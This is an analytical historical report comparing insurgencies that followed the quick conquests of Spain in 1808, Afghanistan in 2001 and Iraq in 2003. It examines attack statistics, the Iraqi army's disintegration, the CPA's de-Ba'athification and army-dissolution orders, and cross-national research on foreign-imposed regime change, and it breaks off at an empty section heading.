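# Insurgency after the rapid defeat of a regime: Spain from 1808, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003

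## Three quick conquests and the resistance that followed

Napoleon's France took over Spain in 1808, the United States and its Afghan allies attacked the Taliban government of Afghanistan in 2001, and an American-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003. Each invader broke the regular forces it faced within weeks or months, took the capital and backed a new government there. Each then spent years fighting scattered opponents, including survivors of the defeated side and people who took up arms only afterwards. Political scientists call the removal of a country's leader or political system by another state foreign-imposed regime change, and these three wars are among the best-known cases. The puzzle in all three is why an army that could destroy a state's forces so quickly could not then stop much smaller and worse-armed groups from fighting on.

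### Terms

An army has suffered conventional defeat when it can no longer fight as formed units. Its divisions and regiments no longer hold ground, answer to a common command or give battle. The term refers only to the organisation. Its members may be dead, in prison, at home or across a border.

An insurgency is a sustained armed campaign against a government or an occupier by irregular groups that mostly avoid open battle. Definitions vary slightly. In *Counterinsurgency in Afghanistan*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Seth Jones defines it by its aim, as a political and military campaign by nonstate actors who want to overthrow a government or secede from a country, using unconventional and sometimes conventional means. This definition is broad enough that Jones also classes the American-backed campaign against the Taliban in 2001 as an insurgency.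 It fits Spain less easily, because many Spanish irregulars fought on behalf of a government that still existed.

Guerrilla is Spanish for "small war", and in English it means both a fighter and a method that relies on ambush, raid and dispersal. English took the word from the Spanish war that began in 1808, when fighters used an existing method on a new scale. *Guerrillas in Spain from the Peninsular to the Carlist War* points out that the Dutch had fought this way against Spain in the Eighty Years War, and that Spaniards had done so in the War of Succession of 1701–1714 and against France in 1793–1795.

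In this report, "the occupier" means the foreign power that holds the country after the invasion, together with the local government it installs or supports. The term also has a legal meaning, which fits some of the three cases better than others. In Iraq the coalition powers were legally occupiers until 28 June 2004, when they handed authority to an interim Iraqi government. In Afghanistan the United Nations Security Council endorsed the agreement that brought Hamid Karzai to power in December 2001, and Afghans later elected him president. The report uses the term loosely for all three countries to describe who held the ground, without judging who had the right to hold it.

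### Spain, 1808–1810

Spain was an ally of France when French troops first arrived. In October 1807 the two governments agreed to partition Portugal, and a French corps of 25,000 men crossed Spain and entered Lisbon on 30 November against almost no resistance. From February 1808 another 70,000 French soldiers came over the Pyrenees and took key Spanish fortresses by force or trickery. According to World History Encyclopedia, they took armed grenadiers into Barcelona under blankets, after persuading the governor to admit them as a convoy of wounded men.

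The Spanish royal family was meanwhile divided. A riot at Aranjuez in March forced King Charles IV to abdicate in favour of his son Ferdinand, and both then appealed to Napoleon for support. He brought them to Bayonne, just inside France, pressed each into giving up the crown in early May, sent them into captivity and made his brother Joseph king of Spain. This had taken him little effort, and he now had 20,000 French troops in the capital, a compliant dynasty of his own on the throne and no Spanish army in the field against him.

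The rising began before the transfer of the crown was complete. On 2 May crowds in Madrid killed about 150 French soldiers, and Marshal Murat's troops crushed them and shot hundreds of people over the following days. In the last week of May insurgents killed the pro-French governors of Badajoz, Cartagena and Cádiz, and provincial committees called juntas began to raise armies. Napoleon predicted that he would lose no more than 12,000 men in the war. In July, at Bailén in Andalusia, a Spanish regular army forced General Dupont to surrender with 18,000 men. This was the first major defeat of a French army in the Napoleonic Wars. Joseph fled Madrid and the French withdrew behind the river Ebro.

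The French therefore had to conquer Spain twice, and only the second conquest resembles those of Afghanistan and Iraq. Napoleon came in person in the autumn with 278,000 men. Between 10 and 30 November 1808 he beat the Spanish armies at Espinosa, Gamonal, Tudela and Somosierra, and on 4 December he entered Madrid. A British force under Sir John Moore escaped by sea from Corunna in January 1809. Zaragoza held out until February, in a siege that killed 54,000 Spaniards, two-thirds of them civilians, and 10,000 Frenchmen.

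Spain kept fighting after the fall of Madrid, which by the standards of Napoleon's earlier wars should have ended the conflict. In July 1809, less than eight months later, a Spanish army of 30,000 stood beside the British at Talavera. That November the French routed the main Spanish field army at Ocaña, south of Madrid, which opened the way into Andalusia. By 5 February 1810 they were besieging Cádiz, the seat of what remained of the Spanish government. Even then, the Spanish launched several counter-offensives in early 1810.

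Organised resistance in Spain did not "resume" on any clear date, because the regular war never stopped and the guerrilla war grew alongside it. World History Encyclopedia puts the Spanish and Portuguese partisans at between 35,000 and 50,000, most of them working from the mountains against convoys, couriers and isolated detachments. According to *Guerrillas in Spain*, no part of the occupied country outside the main cities was far from irregular resistance, and the guerrillas had more sway over Navarra than the French did. The study also reports that this resistance shaded into pillage, murder and banditry, which makes any headcount doubtful. World History Encyclopedia states that guerrillas killed more French soldiers than the major battles did, but it gives no tally, so the claim is best treated as an indication of scale. The firmest sign of the war's growth is the size of the French force,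 which rose from 70,000 men in the spring of 1808 to 278,000 that autumn and about 300,000 by early 1810.

### Afghanistan, 2001–2008

The Taliban, an Islamist movement from the Pashtun south, had sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American campaign against them began on 7 October. It relied on air power, small teams of special forces and intelligence officers, and Afghan allies who did most of the ground fighting. The main ally was the Northern Alliance, which had held only a small area north-east of Kabul. American aircraft dropped 18,000 bombs, 10,000 of them precision weapons. *Unbeatable*, a study of the Taliban that draws on interviews with their leaders and field commanders, cites an estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 Taliban dead, though the exact number is unknown. The regime fell in under three months, and Jones puts American casualties at a dozen.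 Karzai's interim administration took office on 22 December. By early 2002 the Islamic Emirate, as the Taliban had named their state, no longer existed as a physical entity, and its leader, Mullah Omar, had fled to Pakistan.

Historians disagree about when the Afghan insurgency started. Jones dates it to April 2002, when Taliban and allied fighters attacked in Kandahar, Khost, Nangarhar, Kabul and other provinces, but notes that others prefer June 2004. *Unbeatable* falls between the two. It describes small groups operating in five southern and eastern provinces in late 2002 and 2003, a leadership council forming in the Pakistani city of Quetta in March 2003, and a concerted return to the south beginning in 2004. The disagreement is mostly about how much violence counts as a campaign. If "sustained" is read strictly, the insurgency took a year or two to form after the defeat, and many people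 mistook the relative quiet of that period for peace.

The insurgency then grew steeply. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Afghan Insurgency Still A Potent Force*, 2005 was the deadliest year since the invasion, with about 1,500 casualties, even though forecasters had predicted that spring that the insurgency would soon end. The campaign group Human Rights Watch collected reports of two suicide attacks in 2003, six in 2004, 21 in 2005 and at least 136 in 2006. From 2005 to 2006, the number of improvised bomb attacks in Kabul, the south and the east rose from 865 to 1,745, according to American military figures in Stars and Stripes' *NATO and Afghanistan* (2007).

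Estimates of deaths are less consistent. Human Rights Watch counted more than 4,400 Afghans killed in 2006, twice its figure for the year before. *Insurgent activity rising in Afghanistan, says official report* (2006), in the Indiana Daily Student, reported that a joint board of Afghan and international officials had counted 3,700 deaths by that November. Human Rights Watch's figure for 2005 would be about 2,200, well above the Institute of Peace's 1,500, so the counts plainly covered different things. The sources agree that deaths were rising and that 2006 was the year the war became impossible to overlook.

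### Iraq, 2003–2007

The invasion of Iraq is the fastest and best documented of the three conquests. *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (Perry, Darilek and colleagues, 2015), a RAND history for the US Army, dates the main combat from 19 March to 14 April 2003. Baghdad fell in 21 days. The ground force was about five divisions. Two of them, the Army's 3rd Infantry Division and the 1st Marine Division, carried out most of the advance up the Tigris and Euphrates valley, bypassing cities where they could. A British division took the south. In the north, American special forces and paratroopers worked with Kurdish fighters to pin down Iraqi units.

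Most of the Iraqi army chose not to fight. Sanctions had run down its equipment, and Saddam Hussein, who feared coups more than invasion, had stationed much of the army facing the Kurds and Iran. The stiffest opposition came from paramilitaries in towns along the supply route, such as Nasiriyah, Samawah and Najaf. It surprised the American corps commander, William Wallace, who remarked that this enemy was "different from the one we war gamed against". The American command eventually used most of its operational reserve to guard the road behind its leading units. Perry and colleagues regard the paramilitary resistance as an attempt at guerrilla warfare that failed because it lacked popular support, though with hindsight it was also an early example of the insurgency that followed.

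On 1 May 2003 President George W. Bush announced from the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, under a banner reading "Mission Accomplished", that "major combat operations in Iraq have ended". The US Army's history of the next phase, *On Point II*, describes the speech as marking "the end of the beginning". The Iraqi army had gone home without surrendering, and the occupation authority formally dissolved it three weeks after the speech.

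Iraq had no quiet interval like Afghanistan's. Perry and colleagues date the insurgency from May 2003 and attribute it to loose coalitions of former members of the ruling Ba'ath party, Iraqi Islamists and foreign fighters. By June 2004 these groups had carried out more than 13,000 attacks, or roughly thirty a day. The rise was uneven. Monthly figures in the Iraq Index from Brookings (2017), a Washington think tank, show an average of eight attacks a day in June 2003, based on incomplete data, and 32 in October. The average fell to 19 in December and January, which looked at the time like improvement, then jumped to 53 in April 2004. Excerpts from a US government audit published by PBS record later peaks in August and November 2004, January 2005 and October 2005, and quote a senior officer who explained that attacks ebbed and flowed as the groups rearmed. In February 2006 the bombing of the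 Golden Mosque in Samarra set off open strife between Sunni and Shia, and by October the daily average was about 180.

### One measure for two of the wars

Attacks per day is the closest thing to a common measure, but it is available only for Afghanistan and Iraq, since nobody kept such a count in Napoleonic Spain. The Iraq figures come from Brookings and, for the later period, from *DOD Should Provide Congress and the American Public with Monthly Data* (2007) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. For Afghanistan, the joint board's figure of about 130 attacks a month gives an average for 2005, and *Afghanistan* (Radin and Roggio, 2008) gives daily averages for the first halves of 2007 and 2008.

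| Year | Iraq, attacks per day (lowest and highest months) | Afghanistan, attacks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 (June, incomplete) to 32 (October, November) | – |
| 2004 | 19 (January) to 77 (August, November) | – |
| 2005 | 45 (March) to 100 (October) | about 4 (whole year) |
| 2006 | 75 (January) to about 180 (October) | – |
| 2007 | 123 (August) to about 180 (June), January to August only | 12.4 (January to mid-July) |
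| 2008 | – | 18.4 (January to mid-July) |

In 2005, Iraq saw more than ten times as many attacks as Afghanistan, although the two countries had broadly similar populations. The rates of growth were much closer. Attacks rose five- to sixfold in Iraq between October 2003 and October 2006, and a little over fourfold in Afghanistan between 2005 and the first half of 2008. Both wars were several times more violent in their fourth or fifth year than at the start, whereas one would expect violence to fall if the fighting had been the last effort of a beaten side.

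GAO explains that the Iraqi series counts attacks that insurgents started, such as bombs, ambushes, sniping, mortar fire and assassinations, and excludes coalition raids and searches. It includes only attacks that coalition troops saw or heard about, so it probably undercounts fighting between Shia militias and attacks on Iraqi forces in areas with few foreign soldiers. For June 2006, Brookings reports 100 attacks a day, while GAO reports 121. The Afghan figures come from two bodies, one counting "insurgent attacks" and the other "Taliban-related incidents", so some of the apparent rise may come from the change of compiler.

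A deeper problem is that attack counts measure contact between insurgents and their enemies, so a growing insurgency can produce few incidents where the occupier has few troops. The low Afghan counts of the early years are consistent with a weak Taliban, but also with one that was active in villages foreign soldiers never visited.

Estimates of the number of fighters are available for Spain as well, but they are even less reliable. Spain and Portugal had an estimated 35,000 to 50,000 partisans. The Brookings series for Iraq lists about 5,000 insurgents in November 2003, 20,000 by July 2004 and between 15,000 and 20,000 for most of the next two years. Jones reports estimates of 5,000 to 10,000 full-time Taliban, but warns that such counts are notoriously difficult because insurgents hide and many of them fight only some of the time. In Iraq, for example, a March 2007 estimate that included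 part-time supporters came to about 70,000 for the Sunni groups alone. Even so, the insurgents were clearly outnumbered in every case. The French had some 300,000 men in the peninsula in 1810, and the coalition in Iraq had between about 139,000 and 183,000 from 2003 to 2006.

### How the cases differ

Spain differs from the other two cases because its conventional defeat was never complete. Its regular armies lost most of their battles but kept re-forming, a government survived at Cádiz, and from 1809 a British army under Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, fought beside them from a base in Portugal that the Royal Navy could supply. French commanders had to scatter their troops to hunt guerrillas, but scattered troops risked meeting a field army, and massing them against Wellington meant giving up the countryside. No American commander in Afghanistan or Iraq faced that choice.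 Because the Spanish guerrillas fought while regular armies were also in the field, it is hard to separate what each achieved.

The Taliban had taken up arms only in 1994. They captured Kabul in 1996 and never held the whole country. Their state had an annual budget of about $80 million and could not run basic public services. By Jones's account, their army had no formal military structure, and individual commanders recruited, paid and supplied their own men. Losing the government weakened such an organisation much less than it would have weakened a modern army, since the Taliban had operated without a government only a few years before. A great many Afghans welcomed the regime's fall, so national loyalty to the old rulers cannot explain the later insurgency.

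Iraq had a large modern state. The country could pump 2.5 million barrels of oil a day and had 34,000 registered doctors. The Ba'ath party had governed for more than thirty years through ministries, state-owned companies, a big army and several security services, and a great many people depended on these for their pay. No single organisation was behind the resistance that followed. Whereas the Taliban came back in Afghanistan under their old leader, with allies, the Ba'ath party and Saddam Hussein did not return in Iraq. The groups that fought the coalition were mostly new, and their aims often clashed.

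The occupations also differed in how quickly troops arrived. France sent large numbers of soldiers from the start. The United States put 150,000 troops into Iraq in the spring of 2003 and kept the number within about 25 percent of that for the next four years. In Afghanistan it began with a handful of men on the ground. The foreign force there peaked in 2010 at roughly 140,000, about 100,000 of them American, and by then the insurgency was already well established.

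### What three chosen cases cannot show

The wars in Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq are famous because resistance lasted, so they cannot show how often a quick conquest leads to a long insurgency. They would look the same whether long insurgencies followed nine quick conquests in ten or one in ten. Estimating the rate requires counting all quick conquests, including those that led to no long insurgency. The Allied occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945, for example, met no lasting armed resistance.

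Larger collections of cases do not necessarily solve this. Jones and his colleagues at RAND assembled data on 90 insurgencies since 1945 and found that defeating one took 14 years on average. Their data can help explain why some insurgencies succeed and others fail, but they include only insurgencies and so leave out conquests that met no armed resistance afterward.

The same gap affects arguments about causes. Even if the police had collapsed in all three countries, that would not show that the collapse caused the insurgencies, because the police may also have collapsed in conquered countries that stayed quiet. Jones similarly says of his own study of Afghanistan that terrain, ethnic make-up and poverty barely vary within a single country, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

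A few well-documented cases can show step by step how resistance formed, and three are enough to refute the idea that destroying an army and taking a capital must end a war. Comparing regions within each country can also provide some of the variety that the three cases lack. Between February 2005 and February 2007, four of Iraq's eighteen provinces (Baghdad, Anbar, Salah ad Din and Diyala) accounted for 78 per cent of all attacks in the Brookings data. Baghdad averaged 31 a day. The three Kurdish provinces in the north, which had been outside Saddam's control before the war and whose fighters had sided with the invaders, averaged 0.2 a day each. The same invasion brought down the same regime across all eighteen provinces, so the difference between Anbar and the Kurdish north must come from local conditions or from what the occupier did there afterwards.

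## How defeated soldiers and dismissed officials became insurgents

A beaten army can surrender as a body, with its officers still in command. The victor then receives prisoners, weapons and lists of names, and decides when each man goes home. The army can also fall apart, as men leave on their own and take whatever they can use. In *Catastrophic Success*, the political scientist Alexander Downes calls this military disintegration and regards it as one of the two main reasons why foreign-imposed regime change so often goes wrong. The other is that the new leader has to please both his foreign patrons and his own people, two groups that usually want different things.

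An army begins to disintegrate when its soldiers conclude that the war is lost and that nobody will punish them for leaving. Units dissolve, sometimes before the enemy reaches them. The men take home their training, their ties to others from the unit and often their weapons. They lose their pay, and officers also lose a rank that gave them standing among their neighbours. Most never fight again. A minority meet an organiser, perhaps a former superior or a party official, who offers money or a cause and needs people who can lay a mine or plan an ambush. An occupier can interrupt this sequence by detaining men, guarding the arms depots or continuing to pay salaries. In Iraq the coalition did little of this in the weeks when it would have mattered most.

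### The Iraqi army goes home

Much of what researchers know about the Iraqi collapse comes from interviewing and interrogating senior Iraqi officers and officials. Stephen Hosmer's RAND study, *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007), draws on both. These witnesses had good reason to blame Saddam Hussein for the defeat and to deny any part in the violence that followed, but American commanders gave much the same account of the fighting. Most Iraqi soldiers expected to lose and did not think Saddam worth dying for. Air attacks wore down those who stayed, and officers stopped enforcing discipline. One American brigade commander recalled that his troops never found a brigade of the Republican Guard, Saddam's better-equipped force, still fighting as a unit. A Guard corps commander guessed that about 15 per cent of Iraqi forces had fought, and Hosmer thinks even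 that is far too high.

Nearly all of the Iraqi army survived the invasion. Hosmer uses estimates of between 4,350 and 6,050 Iraqi military deaths, and even the higher figure is less than 2 per cent of the 350,000 soldiers whom the occupation authority later left without pay.

In the Gulf War of 1991, American-led forces took more than 85,000 Iraqi prisoners in a 100-hour ground campaign, and in 2003 American leaders again expected whole units to surrender. They planned to use those units, along with the Iraqi police, to keep order and guard the borders. Instead, by 10 April, when Saddam fled Baghdad, hundreds of thousands of soldiers and civil servants, including every senior military commander, had left their posts.

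In Hosmer's account, these desertions helped the insurgents in two ways. They spread officers, militiamen, intelligence staff and party officials across the country. Many had the skills to keep fighting, and some had the motive. The coalition identified, vetted and detained only a small fraction of them. Those still at large included former members of M21, an intelligence directorate that had made bombs, including improvised ones, for assassinations and sabotage. The desertions also deprived the coalition, which had few troops of its own, of the Iraqi forces it had counted on, so even deserters who never joined the insurgency were a loss to it.

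### What Saddam prepared and what he did not

Hosmer rejects the theory that Saddam planned the insurgency, conceding the conventional war and sending his men home to fight as guerrillas. Some observers suspected this because the insurgency followed so soon after the collapse, but investigators found no evidence of such a plan in captured documents or interrogations. Saddam had doubted that the Americans would invade. If they did, he expected his forces to hold out long enough for the coalition to accept a settlement that left him in power. After American troops entered Baghdad, Saddam told a crowd there that his commanders had betrayed him, according to a bodyguard of his son Uday.

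Saddam had organised a local defence of the towns, and much of it survived his government. Before the war he handed out weapons to Ba'ath party members and loyal tribes, who were to harass any force that tried to occupy their area. He stationed party militia in the cities alongside the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force devoted to the regime. He released large numbers of criminals from prison, some of whom later joined the insurgency, and admitted thousands of foreign volunteers. During the invasion these fighters used road ambushes, roadside bombs and suicide vehicle attacks, all of which became standard insurgent methods within the year.

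Iraqi commanders had spread their weapons and ammunition across the country so that coalition bombing could not destroy them in a few strikes. When the army dissolved, the guards left the depots, and the coalition did not have enough troops to replace them at so many sites. Looters emptied many of them. Hosmer writes that this gave would-be insurgents the chance to set up hundreds of hidden caches of rocket-propelled grenades, machine guns and bomb-making materials. A new group in Anbar or Baghdad could therefore start without a foreign supplier or contact with the old army's command. It needed only someone who knew where the shells were and someone who could wire them, and there were plenty of both among the deserters.

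### Orders 1 and 2

Paul Bremer arrived in Baghdad in May 2003 as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led body that governed Iraq for the next year. His first formal act, on 16 May, was Order Number 1, on "de-Ba'athification". It removed everyone in the top four ranks of the Ba'ath party from public employment and banned them from it in future. It also provided for interviews with everyone in the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. Any full party members among these managers would lose their jobs, even if they ranked below the top four. Lower-ranking members outside senior management could stay.

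Estimates of how many people Order 1 affected are rough. Jay Garner, the retired American general who ran the first post-war administration, warned Bremer that it would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Ba'athists underground. Garner opposed the order, and Hosmer thinks its actual effect may have been milder. The policy's reach also changed because an Iraqi commission took over the process in September 2003. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research centre, judges that hard-liners controlled the purge and that it sharpened sectarian tensions. An official who had escaped dismissal in May 2003 therefore could not be sure of still being safe a year later.

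On 23 May, the Coalition Provisional Authority issued Order Number 2, which dissolved the armed forces. Its annex lists the defence ministry, the army, navy and air force, the Republican Guard, the intelligence and security services, Saddam's bodyguards and the paramilitaries, as well as the information ministry and the National Olympic Committee. It does not list the regular police, although critics sometimes write as if Bremer had abolished them too.

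The order cancelled every rank and title that the old regime had granted, backdated all dismissals to 16 April and released conscripts from service. It promised a termination payment, with the amount to be set later, but excluded senior party members from both this payment and any pension. The CPA presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior party member unless he proved otherwise. The men best able to organise a unit therefore lost their profession, income and pensions on the same day.

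The decision to stop paying 350,000 soldiers quickly set off riots in several cities, according to the news digest OODA Loop (2004). On 13 June, 16 men of the American 101st Airborne Division were wounded trying to put down a violent demonstration. The next day their commander, David Petraeus, flew to Baghdad and delivered a blunt message for the authority to Walter Slocombe, Bremer's defence adviser.

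At the end of June the CPA introduced a monthly stipend for men with at least 15 years' service who were not senior Ba'athists. Many had trouble collecting it. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war, heard that a senior officer had queued for two weeks without reaching the front, and had told a British envoy that "if they want to humiliate us, this is the way of doing it".

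### Did the orders cause the insurgency?

Many people believe that the two orders set off the insurgency and were among the worst mistakes of the war, as an article on Middle East Transparent records. This belief combines several claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The Iraqi army had gone home more than a month before Bremer signed his orders, so the orders did not break it up. Even his critics agree on this. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash*, a review that calls the dissolution colossally stupid, reports Downes's view that the Iraqi military had already disintegrated and that Bremer made an existing problem worse. Jonathon Riley, a British general who helped train the new Iraqi forces, told the Iraq Inquiry that the army had disbanded itself and that the population had torn apart most of its infrastructure.

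It is harder to settle whether the coalition could have recalled the soldiers. Slocombe argued that it could not. Fleeing soldiers and looters had stripped the bases down to the pipes and floor tiles, so a recall would have produced what Slocombe, quoted by Hosmer, called "500,000 refugees needing shelter, food, uniforms, weapons". There was also a political objection. Simon Webb, a British defence official who had expected to keep and reform the old army, told the Iraq Inquiry that it later seemed odd to recall a force when the coalition wanted a rather different one.

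The events of June weaken Slocombe's argument somewhat. The men who demonstrated for their salaries and queued for a fortnight to collect a stipend were not hard to find, and they evidently still wanted something from the authorities. The CPA could have registered and paid them at once without housing them in barracks. That would not have produced a working army, since a man may accept an occupier's money and still refuse to fight for him. But it might have kept many of them from looking for another paymaster, and the coalition would have known who they were and where they lived.

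Witnesses' opinions on the effects of Order 2 tend to reflect their own part in the affair. Garner, whom Bremer replaced, considered it a mistake that put hundreds of thousands of breadwinners out of work and within reach of insurgent recruiters. John Sawers, a senior British official, told the Iraq Inquiry that the order may have worsened the insurgency in some areas but was not its fundamental cause. He too had an interest, having advised London at the time that de-Ba'athification was "badly needed". Another witness believed that disbanding the army had fuelled the insurgency and made it much harder to contain. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Order 2 had a long-term impact on the insurgency's development, a weaker claim than saying the order started it.

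The timing of attacks fits this weaker claim. Paramilitaries were already using guerrilla tactics in March 2003, before either order, and attacks rose steeply after both, between June and October. The orders may have contributed to that rise, but so may the looting, the spread of weapons and the conduct of foreign troops over the same months, and the national totals do not show how much each contributed.

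The orders applied to the Shia south as much as to the Sunni centre, and soldiers in Basra lost their pay too, yet most of the later attacks took place in Baghdad and three provinces around it. Unemployment alone therefore explains little. It probably mattered most where people had also lost power, as had the Sunni Arabs who dominated the state under Saddam. The comparison is imperfect, however, because career officers and senior party members were more common in the Sunni areas, so the orders had a greater effect there.

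There is little evidence on how many insurgents had been soldiers. Hosmer reports that, according to former Iraqi officers, most attacks on American troops in 2003 came from party militiamen, Fedayeen and foreign jihadists who had regrouped after the fall of Baghdad. If they were right, the first wave consisted mainly of paramilitaries, whom no occupier would have kept on the payroll. Regular soldiers seem to have mattered more later. A witness told the Iraq Inquiry that some attacks grew more sophisticated as former military people became involved.

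Even if every insurgent had been a former soldier, the estimated 5,000 insurgents of November 2003 would have made up about 1.4 per cent of the 350,000 soldiers who lost their pay, and the 20,000 of July 2004 just under 6 per cent. On these estimates, more than nine in ten former soldiers were not full-time insurgents, so the dismissed army did not go to war as a mass. But with so many former soldiers, an insurgency needed to recruit only a small share of them. A policy that satisfied 95 per cent of the soldiers could still have left more than 17,000 men available.

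Hosmer concludes that some armed resistance was probably inevitable, even with a larger force, an intact army and early elections, because enough people had the means and the will to fight. He also thinks that many more troops at the start, along with other measures to reduce opposition, probably could have kept the insurgency from gaining such a strong foothold. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) argues that an invader should preserve the existing security structures unless it has enough troops to do without them. This condition may explain why dissolving an army does not always have the same result. The Allies abolished the German and Japanese armed forces after 1945 and met no lasting resistance. Those forces had first surrendered on orders from above, and their men went home through prison camps or an organised demobilisation, watched by very large occupying armies.

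### Two centuries of regime changes

Iraq alone cannot show whether broken armies regularly produce insurgencies. To study this question, Downes listed every foreign-imposed regime change he could find between 1816 and 2008, a total of 120 removed leaders. A case counts if another government uses force or threats to remove the person who actually runs a state. The state must remain formally sovereign afterwards, so annexations are excluded. The intervener may invade, issue an ultimatum or work with factions inside the country, and it need not choose the successor or change institutions. Spain in 1808 would probably meet the definition, but the data begin eight years later.

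Under these rules, a single war can count more than once in the totals. British intervention in Afghanistan from 1878, for example, ended the rule of Sher Ali and then that of his son Yakub Khan. The list also includes both invasions and foreign-backed coups, and in a coup the national army may remove the leader and remain intact.

More than 40 per cent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within the next ten years, according to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, a 2011 essay by Downes carried by the history site Bunk. Downes describes several ways this can happen. The new rulers may wage war on the remnants of the old regime, as in Hungary in 1919, where a "White Terror" killed roughly 5,000 supposed Communists and sympathisers. Groups that have lost power may take up arms to recover it, as the Khmer Rouge did for a decade after Vietnam drove them from power in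 Cambodia. Downes puts Iraq's Sunni ex-soldiers in the same category. The new government's policies may also provoke a fresh rebellion, as in Guatemala, where American-backed leaders reversed a land reform and a revolt broke out in 1960, six years after the regime change.

Only the revolt of displaced groups closely resembles what this section has described, so the 40 per cent figure overstates, perhaps greatly, how often members of a defeated army fight on. The figure also does not adjust for the kind of state that attracts foreign intervention. Such states are often poor, weak or divided, which makes civil war more common even without intervention.

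Downes tried to deal with this in two ways. He used matching, which pairs each country that underwent regime change with a similar country that did not, and compared how often civil war broke out in each group. He also compared successful regime changes with failed attempts. This second comparison is useful because outsiders had targeted both sets of countries, so whatever drew the intervener is present in both. He concludes that regime change does make civil war more likely. Replacing only the leader is riskier than other kinds of regime change, and the risk rises further if the army disintegrates.

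Some selection bias survives both methods. Matching can balance only measured traits. Attempts to remove a leader may fail because the target's army is loyal and well run, which may also make the country less prone to civil war. The bias is worst in estimates of the effect of disintegration itself, because armies do not dissolve at random. Iraq's soldiers went home partly because many of them did not want to die for the regime, and a state that commands so little loyalty could well have fallen into civil war some other way. Broken armies would therefore correlate with later insurgencies even if the dispersed soldiers contributed little. The evidence that they did contribute comes mainly from case histories like Iraq's, where researchers can trace particular men and weapons.

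James Lee Ray, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, finds the book persuasive overall but thinks Downes should have been more selective with his control variables, the other factors that the analysis holds constant. A control should not be something that regime change affects. If toppling a government makes a country poorer, and poverty then leads to war, holding income constant will hide part of regime change's effect on war.

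*Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (2010), an earlier statistical article, found that a regime change virtually never causes a civil war unless it comes with a war between states and a change of political institutions as well as of leader. Downes, by contrast, finds the greatest danger where only the leader changes. The two analyses cover different periods, and the 2010 article looks for civil war within five years, whereas his 2011 figure allows ten. A civil war that began more than five years after the regime change, as in Guatemala, can therefore count in his figure but not in the article's. The findings are easier to reconcile on armies, since defeat in a war between states is the most obvious way for an army to disintegrate. Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 met both of the 2010 article's conditions.

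As a check, the article also added 15 countries that were under foreign rule around the Second World War, from Norway to Ethiopia, and recorded the start of a civil war in only one of them, Yugoslavia in 1942. Several of those countries had lost their armies within weeks. This suggests that the long wars in Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq were not the normal result of quick conquest, though the count depends heavily on definitions. Poland, which had one of the largest underground movements in Europe, is not counted as having had a civil war.

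### Dispersed soldiers in Spain, Afghanistan and Syria

Spain had so many soldiers separated from their regiments that Spaniards had a name for them, *dispersos*. After a rout such as Ocaña in 1809, some went home, some turned to robbery and some joined guerrilla bands, bringing military training with them. Unlike the Iraqis, they still had an army to return to. The surviving Spanish government tried to round them up for new regiments, which is one reason its armies kept re-forming after defeats that should have destroyed them.

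Joseph Bonaparte tried something close to what Bremer's critics later recommended. He enrolled captured Spanish soldiers in his own regiments, and many deserted at the first opportunity. These recruits could cross to a rival government with a claim on their loyalty. Iraq had no such government, so the Spanish desertions are weak evidence that recalled Iraqi soldiers would have deserted too.

No order dissolved the Taliban's forces in Afghanistan. The fighters went back to their villages or over the border into Pakistan. Their own commanders had paid them, and few had a state salary or pension to lose. An insurgency still formed, although it took a year or two longer than in Iraq. The Afghan case is the clearest evidence that an insurgency can form without a formal disbandment or mass unemployment among soldiers. The Taliban kept the bond between a commander and his men, which the leadership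 could revive when needed.

Syria is a recent comparison, with the important difference that Syrians themselves overthrew the regime. As rebels closed on Damascus in late 2024, President Bashar al-Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts and uniforms, much as Iraqi soldiers had, and on 8 December Assad fled the country. In January 2025 the new rulers formally dissolved the army, the security agencies and the Syrian Ba'ath party. They also opened centres where former soldiers could hand in their weapons and receive temporary identity papers, a form of registration that Iraq lacked in the first weeks.

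In early March 2025, three months after Assad's fall, gunmen loyal to the old regime attacked government forces along the coast, where much of his Alawite minority lives. Former officers helped organise the attacks. Government troops and allied armed groups put down the rising within days, and well over a thousand people died, most of them Alawite civilians killed by the victors' side. The attackers fit the pattern of a displaced group trying to recover its position, while the massacres look more like Hungary in 1919. The rising's quick failure shows that a dissolved army can produce a revolt without a long war. But unlike American troops in Iraq, Syria's new rulers knew the country well after fighting there for over a decade, and they were not foreign occupiers against whom their opponents could rally other Syrians.

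## What the collapse of government made possible

Brookings estimated that Iraq had about 20,000 insurgents in July 2004, or one for every 1,250 of its roughly 25 million people. In a country with working police, a group that small would find it very hard to operate. Officers notice strangers, recruit informers and make arrests for minor offences that lead them to bigger ones. When officers stop coming to work, organisers can meet, store weapons and threaten witnesses at little risk. Political scientists call a government's practical ability to police, tax and serve its territory "state infrastructural power", and an invader can destroy it in weeks, often without meaning to.

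The loss of courts, salaries and services has slower effects. People with a stolen car or a land dispute take it to whoever can enforce a ruling, whether a tribal elder, a preacher or the head of a militia. Unpaid clerks and policemen look for another patron. The political scientist Daniel Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, describes how crime speeds this up, because people find life without order intolerable and will accept almost anyone who can provide it. Armed groups also earn income from smuggling and extortion. Once their leaders are used to the money and deference, a returning government finds them hard to dislodge. Most people who depend on such leaders do not want a war, but their money and silence are enough to support the few who do.

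### State failure in Afghanistan

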